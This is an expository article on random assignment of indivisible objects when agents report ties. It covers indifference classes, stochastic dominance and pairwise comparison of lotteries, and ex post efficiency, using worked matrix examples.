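# Random assignment when agents report ties: indifference classes, efficiency, envy-freeness and strategyproofness

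## The assignment problem and how a ranking with ties is read

The random assignment problem, sometimes called house allocation, is how to share out indivisible objects by lottery, one to each person, when nobody may pay for a better one. *Incompatibility of Efficiency and Strategyproofness in the Random Assignment Setting with Indifferences* (Aziz, Luo and Rizkallah, 2016) lists car-park spaces, dormitory rooms, kidneys and school seats among the applications.

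A college must assign n rooms to n students, one each. Each student ranks the rooms, and the college knows only these rankings, not how much a student prefers her first choice to her second. A fair draw would settle who gets a single room, but a separate draw for each of many rooms would be wasteful because students want different things. The college therefore needs a rule that turns the whole set of rankings into a lottery over assignments. Ties complicate this rule because a student who rates two rooms equally does not care which she gets, but other students may care a great deal.

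The modern study of the problem goes back to Hylland and Zeckhauser (1979), *The Efficient Allocation of Individuals to Positions*. The paper was partly motivated by Harvard College's need to place freshmen in residence halls. In 1977 the college adopted a procedure that filled first choices before looking at second ones. This gave a student who loved a popular house reason to list a less popular one first, and administrators believed that many did so. Hylland and Zeckhauser proposed a market in probability shares, in which each person receives a budget of artificial money and the procedure buys the best lottery she can afford. This is demanding, because everyone must report numerical utilities. They also discussed the simpler method of drawing lots and letting people choose in turn, and remarked in a footnote that it needs a more complicated procedure when rankings may contain ties.

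Bogomolnaia and Moulin (2001), in *A new solution to the random assignment problem*, worked from rankings alone. They introduced an efficiency criterion for rankings and a rule that meets it, probabilistic serial, but they assumed that nobody reports a tie and left the general case open. Katta and Sethuraman (2004), in a draft titled *A solution to the random assignment problem over the complete domain*, extended probabilistic serial to rankings with ties and proved that ties make some combinations of good properties impossible. The paper was published as *A solution to the random assignment problem on the full preference domain* (Katta and Sethuraman, 2006).

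### From pairwise comparisons to indifference classes

A weak order is a ranking that may contain ties. Formally, it is a relation ≥, read "at least as good as", that is complete and transitive. Completeness means that for any objects x and y, either x ≥ y or y ≥ x, or both. Transitivity means that if x ≥ y and y ≥ z, then x ≥ z. An agent strictly prefers x to y, written x > y, when x ≥ y holds and y ≥ x does not. She is indifferent between x and y, written x ~ y, when both hold.

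Because the ranking is transitive, tied objects fall into separate groups. Completeness gives x ~ x, and the definition of ~ treats x and y alike, so x ~ y means the same as y ~ x. If x ~ y and y ~ z, then x ≥ y ≥ z gives x ≥ z, and z ≥ y ≥ x gives z ≥ x, so x ~ z. The indifference class of an object is the set of all objects that tie with it. If the classes of x and y share an object z, then x ~ z ~ y, so x ~ y and the two classes are the same.

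The classes are also ranked from best to worst. Suppose x > y, and let x' tie with x and y' tie with y. Then x' ≥ x ≥ y ≥ y', so x' ≥ y'. If y' ≥ x' also held, the chain y ≥ y' ≥ x' ≥ x would give y ≥ x, which contradicts x > y. So x' > y', which means that if one member of a class is strictly preferred to one member of another, every member of the first class is strictly preferred to every member of the second. A weak order therefore amounts to an ordered list E1, E2, ..., Em of classes, with E1 the best and m anywhere from 1 (everything ties) to n (no ties).

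Pairwise comparisons can be turned into this list by giving each object a score equal to the number of objects it equals or beats, including itself. Objects with equal scores form a class, and classes with higher scores come first. Suppose a student says that room x beats rooms w, y and z, that w and y tie, and that both beat z. Then x scores 4, w and y score 3 each, and z scores 1, so the list is {x}, {w,y}, {z}. The method works because tied objects equal or beat exactly the same objects, while a strictly better object equals or beats itself as well as everything the worse one does.

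If the student had answered that y and z tie, while still saying that w ties with y and beats z, the scores would still be 4, 3, 3 and 2 and the list would be the same. But the list puts y above z, which contradicts her answer. Anyone who builds classes from pairwise answers should therefore derive the answers back from the list and compare them with the original ones. A mismatch means that the original answers were not transitive.

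Allowing ties greatly increases the number of possible reports. Three objects have 6 strict rankings but 13 weak orders: the 6 strict ones, 6 with two indifference classes, and one in which all three objects tie. Four objects have 24 strict rankings and 75 weak orders. With ties, an agent ranking three objects has 12 possible false reports instead of 5, which matters later for strategyproofness.

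### Ties, gaps and blanks

A tie is a judgement that two objects are equally good. Ranking forms tend to record it the same way as an inability to compare the objects or a decision not to bother comparing them.

Genuine ties seem to be common. In *On the Elicitation of Weak Preferences*, Gerasimou (2021) showed 138 laboratory subjects 50 menus built from six pairs of gift cards, each pair worth £20, and let them pick as many items from a menu as they liked. One menu later determined the subject's reward. A subject who had picked everything on it received a random item, so picking a good item along with a bad one was risky, and a subject who departed from an earlier selection lost some cash. Standard utility maximization fitted the choices of 100 subjects well, after setting aside up to 15 of each subject's 50 choices, and 83% of those 100 showed at least one tie. The six pairs had equal face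 value and shared cards with one another, which makes ties more likely, but an indifferent subject lost nothing by picking a single item, so the design could also miss ties.

Being unable to compare two rooms differs from being indifferent between them, because indifference is transitive and inability to compare need not be. Suppose a student cannot decide between room b, which is quiet and far away, and room c, which is noisy and close. Room d is the same as c but has a slightly better desk. She prefers d to c, but she still cannot decide between b and d. If both hesitations are recorded as ties, then c ~ b ~ d, and transitivity gives c ~ d, although she prefers d. The person processing the form must then reject it or erase a real preference. Differences too small to notice cause similar trouble. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) gives the classic example of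 a thousand cups of coffee, each with one more grain of sugar than the last. No one can taste the difference between neighbouring cups, but the first and last are plainly different. Recording every neighbouring pair as tied would put all thousand cups in one indifference class.

Blanks are probably the more frequent problem in practice. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, someone choosing freely among five objects who knows which one she likes best need not rank the other four. An applicant in a lottery may well end up with one of those four, so her ranking of them matters. Suppose she lists a, leaves b, c and d blank, and the software stores a > {b,c,d}, although she really prefers b to c to d. An efficient rule uses ties to accommodate other people, so she is likely to receive whatever the others want least. The efficiency check can also miss an improvement. Say she gets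 d, and a classmate who is truly indifferent between b and d gets b. Swapping would help her and leave the classmate no worse off, but on the stored rankings no swap helps anybody.

Hylland and Zeckhauser foresaw that people might lump together everything below their top three. They expected little loss because they thought such people would be nearly indifferent. That seems right for someone who left blanks because she did not care, but less convincing for someone who faced a long form or felt sure of getting her first choice. Eliaz and Ok (2006), in *Indifference or indecisiveness?*, argue that an observer may be able to distinguish indifference from indecision by watching what a person chooses. A ranking form collects no such choices, so the remedy is to provide separate marks for "equally good" and "not ranked". From here on, a tie means true indifference.

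### Restricted sets of rankings

Many results hold only on a restricted domain, meaning a limited set of allowed reports. The full domain contains all weak orders, and the strict domain contains only those without ties.

In the dichotomous domain, each agent sorts the objects into at most two classes, acceptable and unacceptable. Katta and Sethuraman motivate it with the example of scheduling jobs on a machine, where each job can run only in certain time slots and all of those slots are equally good. An agent in this domain cares only about her probability of getting an acceptable object.

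The uniform domain can also be motivated by scheduling. Sethuraman and Ye (2018), in *A Note on the Assignment Problem with Uniform Preferences*, consider agents who share one order of the objects, such as earlier slots before later ones, but may each place ties differently. One agent may report slot 1 > slot 2 > slot 3 while another reports {slot 1, slot 2} > slot 3, but nobody ranks a later slot strictly above an earlier one. "Uniform" refers to this common order, so the agents' rankings can differ only in their ties. With three objects, only 4 of the 13 weak orders remain, since each of the two gaps between neighbouring objects either holds a tie or does not.

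A refinement of a weak order is a strict ranking that breaks its ties and keeps all its strict preferences. For example, the ranking {a,b} > c has two refinements, a > b > c and b > a > c. The obvious shortcut is to break ties first and then apply a rule made for strict rankings, but its drawbacks are a recurring issue.

### Lotteries as matrices

A random assignment is a square matrix with a row for each agent and a column for each object. The entry in row i and column x is the probability that agent i gets x. Each row sums to 1 because every agent gets exactly one object, and each column sums to 1 because every object goes to exactly one agent. When all entries are 0 or 1, the matrix describes a deterministic assignment.

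| | a | b | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |
| Agent 2 | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| Agent 3 | 1/4 | 0 | 3/4 |

To carry out the matrix above, the agents' draws must be coordinated. If each agent drew separately from her own row, agents 1 and 2 would both draw b a quarter of the time. A coordinated draw always exists, because the Birkhoff–von Neumann theorem shows that every matrix with non-negative entries whose rows and columns all sum to 1 is a weighted average of deterministic assignments. Here, agents 1, 2 and 3 can receive a, b, c in that order with probability 1/2, b, a, c with probability 1/4, and b, c, a with probability 1/4. This reproduces every entry of the matrix. For example, agent 3 gets c in the first two outcomes, with total probability 1/2 + 1/4 = 3/4.

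The proof removes one deterministic assignment at a time. The entries in any k rows sum to k, and no column sums to more than 1, so the positive entries in those rows must lie in at least k columns. By Hall's marriage theorem, every agent can therefore be matched to a different object with a positive entry. If t is the smallest entry in that matching, we give the matching weight t and subtract t from each of its entries. All rows and columns now sum to 1 − t, so the same argument applies again. Each step makes at least one more entry zero, so the process must stop. In the example, the first matching has weight 1/2.

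Hylland and Zeckhauser run the draw directly on the matrix. They look for a closed loop of positive entries that alternates between steps along a row and steps along a column. In the example, agents 1 and 2 and objects a and b form such a loop. With probability 1/3, the procedure moves 1/2 of agent 1's probability from a to b and 1/2 of agent 2's from b to a. With probability 2/3, it moves 1/4 the other way for both. The expected change in every entry is zero, and at least one entry becomes 0 each time, so repeating the procedure ends in a deterministic assignment. Readers of an early draft then told them about Birkhoff's 1946 proof and von Neumann's 1953 proof.

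The theorem lets researchers study the matrix of individual chances without specifying the joint lottery, an approach that Budish, Che and colleagues credit to Hylland and Zeckhauser in *Designing Random Allocation Mechanisms*. The matrix does leave out some information. For example, the 3 × 3 matrix with 1/3 in every entry can come from a lottery over three assignments or over all six, and these lotteries can differ in quality even though each agent's chances are the same.

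When the numbers of agents and objects differ, dummies make them equal. Five students and three rooms need two dummy rooms that stand for getting nothing. Every student is indifferent between the two dummy rooms, so there is a tie even when students rank the real rooms strictly. This tie is harmless because the dummy rooms are copies of the same object. If there are more objects than agents, dummy agents take the spare objects. Katta and Sethuraman allow dummy agents to have any rankings, but it is convenient to make them indifferent among all objects, because an efficient rule then never gives a dummy agent an object that a real agent would rather have.

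### Class totals

An agent who is indifferent between a and b does not care how her probability is divided between them. She cares only about her class totals. The class total for agent i and class E is the probability that i gets an object in E, which is the sum of the entries in row i over the objects in E. Any utility function consistent with her ranking gives all objects in a class the same value, so her expected utility is the sum, over her classes, of class total times class value.

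Sethuraman and Ye therefore treat two random assignments as equivalent when every agent has the same total probability for each indifference class in both. This report calls such assignments welfare-equivalent. Suppose agents 1 and 2 both report {a,b} > c and agent 3 puts c first. Giving a to agent 1 and b to agent 2 is welfare-equivalent to the reverse, and to choosing between the two by coin toss. A rule for rankings with ties may thus return any of several matrices without making any agent better or worse off, and claims that a rule's outcome is unique usually mean unique up to welfare equivalence.

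Class totals are also the raw material for comparing lotteries. Stochastic dominance, the standard comparison, adds them up from the best class downwards.

### A three-agent example

One small case, due to Katta and Sethuraman, serves for most of what follows. Three agents share the objects a, b and c.

| | Report | E1 | E2 | E3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 | {a,b} > c | {a,b} | {c} | – |
| Agent 2 | a > b > c | {a} | {b} | {c} |
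| Agent 3 | a > c > b | {a} | {c} | {b} |

All three agents have a in their best class, but agent 1's best class also contains b. If she broke her tie in favour of a, her report would match agent 2's. Since only agent 1 has a tie, no two different matrices are welfare-equivalent in this example. The class totals of agents 2 and 3 determine every entry in their rows, and the column sums then determine agent 1's row.

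## Comparing lotteries by indifference class

A student's ranking of rooms does not always determine which of two lotteries over them she prefers. If she ranks a > b > c, she may prefer b for certain to an even chance of a or c, or the reverse, depending on how strongly she prefers a to b and b to c. Stochastic dominance (SD) identifies the pairs of lotteries for which the ranking alone is enough, because one lottery is better however strong those preferences are.

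For an agent with indifference classes E1, ..., Em, listed from best to worst, and a lottery p, let Fk(p) = p(E1) + ... + p(Ek) be the probability that she gets an object from one of her k best classes. Lottery p dominates lottery q if Fk(p) is at least Fk(q) for every k, and strictly dominates q if at least one of these inequalities is strict. If all of them are equalities, the two lotteries have the same class totals and she is indifferent between them. Since Fm is always 1, only m − 1 inequalities need checking.

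Katta and Sethuraman's definition compares, for each object x, the total probability of all objects at least as good as x. This is equivalent to comparing the Fk, because the objects at least as good as x are exactly those in E1 to Ek, where Ek is the class of x. A programmer can still get the comparison wrong by adding probabilities one object at a time in the order the form stores them. If a and b tie, the running sum after a alone is not one of the Fk and should not be compared.

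Here are three lotteries as agent 1, who reports {a,b} > c, compares them.

| Lottery | a | b | c | F1 | F2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| p | 0 | 3/4 | 1/4 | 3/4 | 1 |
| p' | 3/4 | 0 | 1/4 | 3/4 | 1 |
| q | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1/6 | 5/6 | 1 |

For agent 1, lottery q strictly dominates p and p', although it gives a lower probability of b than p does and a lower probability of a than p' does. Moving the whole 3/4 from b to a turns p into p' and changes neither F1 nor F2 for her, so she is indifferent between them. For agent 2, who reports a > b > c, p' strictly dominates p because F1 is 0 under p and 3/4 under p', while F2 is 3/4 under both. SD ranks every pair of lotteries for any agent with just two indifference classes, such as agent 1, because only F1 can differ.

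### Dominance and expected utility

A utility function respects a weak order if it gives tied objects the same utility and strictly better objects a higher one. A lottery p dominates a lottery q if and only if p has at least as much expected utility as q under every utility function that respects the weak order.

To prove it, let uk be the utility of the objects in Ek, so that u1 > u2 > ... > um. Let gk be the gap between uk and the utility of the next class down. An agent who gets an object from Ek has the utility of the worst class, um, plus all the gaps from gk downwards. She therefore collects the gap gk exactly when her object comes from one of her k best classes, which happens with probability Fk(p). So

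expected utility of p = um + g1 × F1(p) + g2 × F2(p) + ...,

with one term for each of the m − 1 gaps. The expected utility of p minus that of q is then the sum of the terms gk × (Fk(p) − Fk(q)).

All the gaps are positive, so if p dominates q, every term is zero or more and p is at least as good whatever the utilities are. If the dominance is strict, some term is positive and p is strictly better whatever the utilities are. For the converse, suppose p does not dominate q. Then for some j, Fj(p) is less than Fj(q) by an amount d > 0. Choose utilities with gj = 1 and every other gap equal to d/m. The term for j is −d. Each of the other m − 2 terms is at most d/m, so they sum to less than d, and q has the higher expected utility.

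Brandl (2013) states this well-known result for rankings with ties in *Efficiency and Incentives in Randomized Social Choice*. *Randomised Social Choice*, a library of machine-checked proofs, also includes it. *Unambiguous Efficiency of Random Allocations* (2024) considers a planner who knows only how people rank the objects and that they maximize expected utility. The comparisons she can make with certainty are exactly those of stochastic dominance.

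### Incomparable lotteries

With three or more classes, the inequalities can point in different directions. For example, agent 3 reports a > c > b. Suppose she compares her row in the example matrix above, which gives her a with probability 1/4 and c with probability 3/4, with an equal chance of all three objects.

| Lottery | a | c | b | F1 | F2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Her row | 1/4 | 3/4 | 0 | 1/4 | 1 |
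| Equal chances | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 2/3 |

Equal chances are better on F1 and her row is better on F2, so neither lottery dominates. By the formula above, the expected utility of her row minus that of equal chances is g2/3 − g1/12, where g1 is the utility gap between a and c and g2 the gap between c and b. She prefers her row if g1 is less than four times g2. With utilities 3, 2 and 0 for a, c and b, her row is worth 2.25 and equal chances about 1.67. With utilities 10, 1 and 0, her row is worth 3.25 and equal chances about 3.67. Both sets of utilities fit her report, so the college cannot tell from it which lottery she would choose.

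### What breaking ties does to dominance

Suppose the college's software cannot store ties and records agent 1's report {a,b} > c as a > b > c. One lottery gives her b for certain, and another gives her an even chance of a or c. Under her true ranking, F1 is 1 for the first lottery and 1/2 for the second, so the first strictly dominates. Under the stored ranking, F1 is 0 for the first and 1/2 for the second, but F2 is 1 for the first and 1/2 for the second, so the two are incomparable even though agent 1 prefers the first.

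Breaking ties can never create a false dominance relation, because if p dominates q under a strict refinement of a weak order, p also dominates q under the weak order itself. The refinement ranks all the objects in E1 to Ek above all the others, so each Fk, the total probability of the objects in E1 to Ek, is also one of the running sums of the refinement. For n objects in m classes, the refinement imposes n − 1 inequalities, and the weak order imposes only m − 1 of these.

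Breaking ties can, however, make an agent appear to gain from a change she is indifferent to. If agent 1's tie between a and b is broken to give a > b > c, getting a for certain strictly dominates getting b for certain, even though she likes them equally. A rule that uses this ranking may then keep a for her rather than give it to someone who wants it.

The converse holds in a limited form. If p dominates q under the weak order, then p also dominates q under some refinement of it. One such refinement ranks the objects within each class by p(x) − q(x), largest first. Within a class, the running total of these differences from the top of the ranking cannot rise once it has fallen. The total is at least zero at the start and end of each class, because p dominates q under the weak order, so it never drops below zero in between. In the example, the difference is 1 for b and −1/2 for a, so this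 refinement is b > a > c, and p dominates q under it.

The right refinement depends on which two lotteries are being compared. To correctly compare getting a for certain with an even chance of b or c, the software would have to rank a first. No way of breaking the tie in advance reproduces all of agent 1's comparisons, so any test of efficiency or fairness should use the indifference classes themselves.

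### Strong and weak requirements

Envy-freeness requires that an agent not prefer another agent's lottery to her own, and strategyproofness requires that she not prefer a lottery she could have obtained with a false report. Because SD cannot compare every pair of lotteries, each property has a strong and a weak version. The strong version requires her own lottery to dominate the alternative, so an incomparable alternative violates it. The weak version requires only that the alternative not strictly dominate her own lottery, so it permits incomparable alternatives. In terms of utilities, the strong version guarantees that she does not prefer the alternative under any utilities consistent with her ranking, and the weak version guarantees this only for some of them. Similarly, SD-efficiency excludes only improvements that the rankings alone establish, and a stronger notion would require efficiency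 for every set of utilities consistent with the rankings.

The weak reading compares an agent's lottery with each alternative separately, so it rules out less than it first appears to. Suppose an agent ranks a > b > c and receives the lottery (0.3, 0.3, 0.4), with the probabilities in that order. Suppose she could get (0.5, 0, 0.5) or (0.2, 0.6, 0.2) by lying. Neither strictly dominates her lottery. But the first is better for her if the gap in utility between a and b is at least as large as the gap between b and c, and the second is better if it is not. She therefore prefers at least one of them to her lottery, whatever her utilities are. A weakly strategyproof rule can thus leave an agent with a profitable lie under every utility function that fits her ranking, as long as no single lie is profitable under all of them.

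The strong reading also has a problem when a relation ranks very few pairs of lotteries. Brandt, Lederer and Suksompong (2022), in *Incentives in Social Decision Schemes with Pairwise Comparison Preferences*, consider a relation for voters that compares two lotteries only if one of them gives a single outcome with certainty. Under this relation, even a voting rule that returns the same uniform lottery for all ballots fails strong strategyproofness, because the relation does not rank the uniform lottery as at least as good as itself. SD avoids this problem because every lottery dominates itself. Under SD, however, a theorem about one version of strategyproofness, strong or weak, may still fail for the other.

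### Pairwise comparison

Pairwise comparison (PC) ranks every pair of lotteries by comparing one independent draw from each. An agent prefers p to q if p is more likely to give the better object than q is. Draws from the same class count for neither side. The margin of p over q is the sum of p(Ej) × q(Ek) − q(Ej) × p(Ek) over all pairs of classes with Ej better than Ek, and p is at least as good as q if the margin is zero or more.

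In agent 3's choice above, her row yields a while equal chances yield c or b with probability 1/4 × 2/3 = 1/6, and it yields c while equal chances yield b with probability 3/4 × 1/3 = 1/4. Her row therefore gives the better object with probability 5/12. Equal chances give the better object only when they yield a and her row yields c, which has probability 1/3 × 3/4 = 1/4. The remaining 1/3 is a draw. PC ranks her row higher, by a margin of 5/12 − 1/4 = 1/6.

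PC ranks every pair of lotteries because the margin is always positive, negative or zero. However, it treats all strict preferences as equally strong, so an agent 3 with utilities 10, 1 and 0 would disagree with the PC ranking. *Arrovian Aggregation of Convex Preferences* (Brandl and Brandt, 2017) also describes the relation in terms of regret, where an agent prefers the lottery she is less likely to regret having chosen. This reading needs some care in an assignment problem because PC assumes that the two draws are independent, whereas two agents never receive the same object. The margin of another agent's lottery over one's own is therefore not the chance of envying her after the draw.

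PC extends SD, meaning that it agrees with SD wherever SD ranks two lotteries. Aziz, Brandl and Brandt (2015), in *Universal Pareto dominance and welfare for plausible utility functions*, derive this from a theorem of Peter Fishburn, but there is also a short direct proof. For a fixed q, the score of a class is the probability that q yields something worse minus the probability that q yields something better. The margin of p over q is the expected score of p. The score never rises going down the classes, so the gap formula applies with gaps of zero or more. If p dominates q, the expected score of p is therefore at least that of q, which is zero because two independent draws from q are equally likely to win. So the margin of p over q is zero or more.

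Strict dominance also gives a strictly positive margin. Let Ek be the best class at which F differs between p and q. Then p(Ek) exceeds q(Ek), so p(Ek) is positive. If we score the classes against p instead, the score drops from Ek to the next class by their combined probability under p, so the drop is positive. This gives q a lower expected score than p. Since p scores zero against itself, the margin of q over p is negative.

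The proof also indicates why PC can produce cycles. When an agent compares lotteries with one fixed lottery, she behaves as if she maximized expected utility, with the scores as her utilities. But the scores change when the fixed lottery changes. Brandl and Brandt give this example for an agent who ranks a > b > c > d.

| Lottery | a | b | c | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| y | 2/5 | 0 | 0 | 3/5 |
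| z | 0 | 3/5 | 0 | 2/5 |

Lottery x beats y because its outcome, c, is better than y's with probability 3/5 and worse with probability 2/5. Lottery y beats z because it wins with probability 10/25, whenever it yields a, and loses with probability 9/25, when it yields d and z yields b. But z beats x by 3/5 to 2/5. This cycle is known as the Steinhaus–Trybula paradox.

Such a cycle needs at least four objects or, in a ranking with ties, at least four indifference classes. With three classes, the margin of p over q equals (1 − p(E3)) × (1 − q(E1)) − (1 − q(E3)) × (1 − p(E1)). PC therefore ranks lotteries by a single ratio, the chance of avoiding the worst class divided by the chance of missing the best class, so it cannot cycle, however many objects the classes contain. A lottery that is certain to give a best object has an infinite ratio and comes first. Agent 3's row has a ratio of 4/3 and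 equal chances have a ratio of 1, so PC ranks the row higher.

An agent can still choose when its preferences over lotteries cycle, because von Neumann's minimax theorem guarantees that any closed and convex set of lotteries contains one that no other lottery in the set beats. But cycles can make step-by-step improvement fail. Brandt and colleagues construct a case with eight voters and five alternatives in which every sequence of PC improvements from a certain lottery leads back to that lottery and never reaches an efficient outcome.

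Other relations rank every pair without cycles, but they make stronger assumptions about the agent. Brandl discusses two lexicographic ones. The downward version compares the probabilities of the best class and moves to the next class only if they are equal, so agent 3 would choose equal chances, because 1/3 exceeds 1/4. The upward version starts from the worst class, where a lower probability is better, so she would choose her row. In both, a tiny difference in one class outweighs any differences in the classes compared after it. Assuming equally spaced utilities is less extreme, but when there are ties it requires choosing a scale, which PC does not. For {a,b} > c > d, the utilities could be 2, 2, 1 and 0, with equal steps between classes, or 2.5, 2.5, 1 and 0, which averages over the ways of breaking the tie. A 45% chance of a with d otherwise is worse than c for certain on the first scale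 and better on the second.

PC recognizes more improvements than SD, so fewer assignments are efficient under PC. Envy-freeness requires each agent to find her own lottery at least as good as anyone else's, and PC gives a single version of this requirement that lies between the strong and weak SD versions. Becker, Brandt and Rammohan (2026), in *Efficient and Envy-free Random Assignment Beyond Expected Utility*, find that probabilistic serial often violates PC-efficiency and that serving agents in random order can violate PC-envy-freeness, even when nobody reports a tie.

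## Ex post efficiency when agents are indifferent

Stochastic dominance compares an agent's chances before the draw. Ex post efficiency is an older and simpler test, applied to what everyone holds after the draw.

One deterministic assignment Pareto-dominates another if it gives no agent an object from a worse indifference class and gives at least one agent an object from a better one. An assignment is Pareto-efficient if no other assignment dominates it. Unlike agents with strict rankings, agents with ties can exchange objects without anyone gaining or losing, so several efficient assignments may be equally good for every agent.

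### Two agents and a coin

The effect of a tie shows up with just two agents and two objects.

| Agent 1 | Agent 2 | a to agent 1, b to agent 2 | b to agent 1, a to agent 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| a > b | a > b | efficient | efficient |
| {a,b} | a > b | inefficient | efficient |
| {a,b} | {a,b} | efficient | efficient |

Suppose the college tosses a fair coin to choose between the two assignments. If both agents report a > b, both outcomes are efficient, because the agent who gets b can improve only at the other's expense. If agent 1 is indifferent and agent 2 prefers a, agent 2 gets a only with probability 1/2, although she could have it for certain without making agent 1 worse off. Any lottery with the same probabilities has this problem, because the matrix with 1/2 in every entry has only one decomposition into deterministic assignments.

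Software that stored agent 1's tie as a > b would use the first row of the table and accept the coin. *Allocation of an indivisible object on the full preference domain* (Korpeoglu, 2017) describes the same loss when a single object goes to an indifferent agent whom the rule treats as wanting it. *New descriptions of serial dictatorship for object allocation with indifferences* (Sandholtz and Tai, 2024) points out that serving agents in turn also has this defect if an early agent breaks her tie carelessly.

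Breaking ties can also make an efficient assignment look inefficient. Suppose both agents are indifferent between a and b, but the software stores b > a for agent 1 and a > b for agent 2. It will then reject the assignment that gives a to agent 1 and b to agent 2, even though that assignment is efficient. An efficient assignment stays efficient under any refinement of the rankings that puts each agent's assigned object at the top of its indifference class. An inefficient assignment fails under any refinement that does the same for the objects agents would get in a dominating assignment. Testing one arbitrary refinement therefore can't establish whether an assignment is efficient under the original rankings.

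### Checking a single assignment

A computer can check whether a deterministic assignment is efficient without comparing it with every other assignment. It draws an arrow from agent i to agent j if i likes j's object at least as much as her own, and marks the arrow if she likes it strictly more. The assignment is inefficient exactly when there is a trading cycle, which is a closed loop of arrows with at least one marked.

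If each agent in the loop takes the object of the agent she points to, nobody loses and the agent with the marked arrow gains. If the loop passes through an agent twice, it splits into shorter loops, one of which keeps the marked arrow. For the converse, suppose another assignment dominates the current one, and let every agent point to the current holder of the object she would get. Each agent then points to exactly one agent and has exactly one agent pointing to her, so the arrows form separate loops, and at least one loop contains an agent who gains. A computer can run the test by looking, for each marked arrow from i to j, for a path of arrows from j back to i. With 100 agents there are at most 9,900 arrows.

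With strict rankings, every arrow is marked. Ties add unmarked arrows, which represent agents who would trade without gaining. A program written for strict rankings omits these arrows, so it misses the improvement in the two-agent example.

In the three-agent example, where the reports are {a,b} > c, a > b > c and a > c > b, three of the six assignments are efficient.

| Agent 1 | Agent 2 | Agent 3 | Efficient? |
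|---|---|---|---|
| b | a | c | yes |
| b | c | a | yes |
| c | b | a | yes |
| a | b | c | no |
| a | c | b | no |
| c | a | b | no |

The first assignment dominates all three inefficient ones, so an efficient assignment never gives a to agent 1 or b to agent 3. If agent 1 preferred a to b instead of being indifferent between them, the fourth assignment would also be efficient.

### From assignments to matrices

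Basteck and Ehlers (2026), in *Strategy-Proof and Minimally Wasteful Random Assignment*, define a lottery over deterministic assignments as ex post efficient if it gives positive probability only to efficient assignments. A random assignment matrix is ex post efficient if at least one such lottery produces it, but this does not guarantee that the college's software will find that lottery.

The example matrix from the first section is not ex post efficient because it gives agent 1 object a with probability 1/2, and every assignment that gives her a is inefficient. Its decomposition put weight 1/2 on the assignment (a, b, c). Moving that weight to (b, a, c) would raise agent 2's chance of a from 1/4 to 3/4 and leave the other two agents as well off as before.

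For other matrices the answer depends on the decomposition. *Ordinal Efficiency and Dominated Sets of Assignments* (Abdulkadiroğlu and Sönmez, 2003) gives an example with four agents and strict rankings. Agents 1 and 2 report a > b > c > d, and agents 3 and 4 report b > a > d > c.

| | a | b | c | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 | 0 |
| Agent 2 | 0 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |
| Agent 3 | 0 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |
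| Agent 4 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 | 0 |

Agents 1 and 4 share a and c, while agents 2 and 3 share b and d. The matrix thus gives each pair a fair coin flip, but does not determine how the two flips are related. If agent 1 gets a exactly when agent 2 gets b, the possible outcomes, in agent order, are a, b, d, c and c, d, b, a, and both are efficient. If instead agent 1 gets a exactly when agent 3 gets b, the outcomes are a, d, b, c and c, b, d, a. Each agent's chances are the same as before, but both outcomes are inefficient, because agents 2 and 4 would both gain by exchanging d and c in the first, and b and a in the second. If the flips are independent, the outcome is inefficient half the time.

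An ex post efficient random assignment can have a decomposition that includes Pareto-dominated assignments only when there are at least four agents. In their 2016 paper on rankings with indifferences, Aziz and colleagues prove that with three agents, ex post efficiency coincides with SD-efficiency, even when agents report ties. SD-efficiency is generally a stricter condition, under which every decomposition contains only Pareto-optimal assignments.

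The relation between the coins can affect fairness even when every outcome is efficient. *Decomposition Envy-Freeness in Random Assignment* (Kawase, Suksompong and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with three agents who all rank a > b > c and have equal chances of each object. If the lottery uses only the three assignments that rotate the objects among the agents, agent 2 prefers agent 1's object to her own with probability 2/3. If it uses all six assignments equally, the probability is 1/2.

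### A complication that only ties create

When agents report ties, one random assignment can be ex post efficient while a welfare-equivalent one is not. Suppose that in the previous example all four agents are indifferent between c and d, so that agents 1 and 2 report a > b > {c,d} and agents 3 and 4 report b > a > {c,d}. The matrix above is still ex post efficient, by the same decomposition. If agents 1 and 2 instead share c and agents 3 and 4 share d, with the shares of a and b unchanged, every agent's welfare stays the same but the assignment is no longer ex post efficient.

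| | a | b | c | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 | 0 |
| Agent 2 | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |
| Agent 3 | 0 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |
| Agent 4 | 1/2 | 0 | 0 | 1/2 |

Each agent's total probability for each indifference class is the same in the second matrix as in the first. But if agent 1 gets c, agent 2 must get b, agent 3 must get d and agent 4 must get a. If agent 1 gets a, agent 2 must get c, agent 3 must get b and agent 4 must get d. The second matrix can only be decomposed into these two assignments, and in the first of them agents 2 and 4 would both gain by swapping b and a. The second matrix is therefore not ex post efficient, although every agent values it as much as the first.

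A rule for rankings with ties should therefore not pick an arbitrary matrix from a set of welfare-equivalent ones and leave the choice of lottery for later. Agents don't care how their probability is divided among tied objects, but that division restricts which agents can receive good objects at the same time. It is safer to keep the lottery itself, or to call a matrix ex post efficient whenever some welfare-equivalent matrix can be implemented as a lottery over Pareto efficient assignments.

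### Robust ex post efficiency

Aziz, Mackenzie and colleagues (2014), in *Structure and complexity of ex post efficient random assignments*, propose a stricter condition, robust ex post efficiency, which requires every decomposition of a random assignment to contain only efficient assignments. They assume strict rankings, but the same definition works with ties.

They show that a matrix is robust exactly when no inefficient assignment uses only its positive entries. If an inefficient assignment does, the Birkhoff–von Neumann procedure can start by removing it, so it appears in some decomposition. The converse holds because every assignment in a decomposition uses only positive entries.

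Robustness therefore depends only on which entries are zero, while ordinary ex post efficiency also depends on their sizes. With the strict four-agent rankings above, random serial dictatorship, which serves the agents in a random order, gives agents 1 and 2 the objects a, b, c, d with probabilities 5/12, 1/12, 5/12 and 1/12. Agents 3 and 4 get them with probabilities 1/12, 5/12, 1/12 and 5/12. This matrix is ex post efficient because serving agents in turn always produces an efficient assignment when rankings are strict. Exchanging the two pairs' rows gives another matrix with no zeros, but it is not ex post efficient. Agent 1 or 2 now holds b with probability 10/12 and a with probability 2/12. So in every decomposition, with probability at least 8/12, one of them holds b while agent 3 or 4 holds a, and both would prefer to trade.

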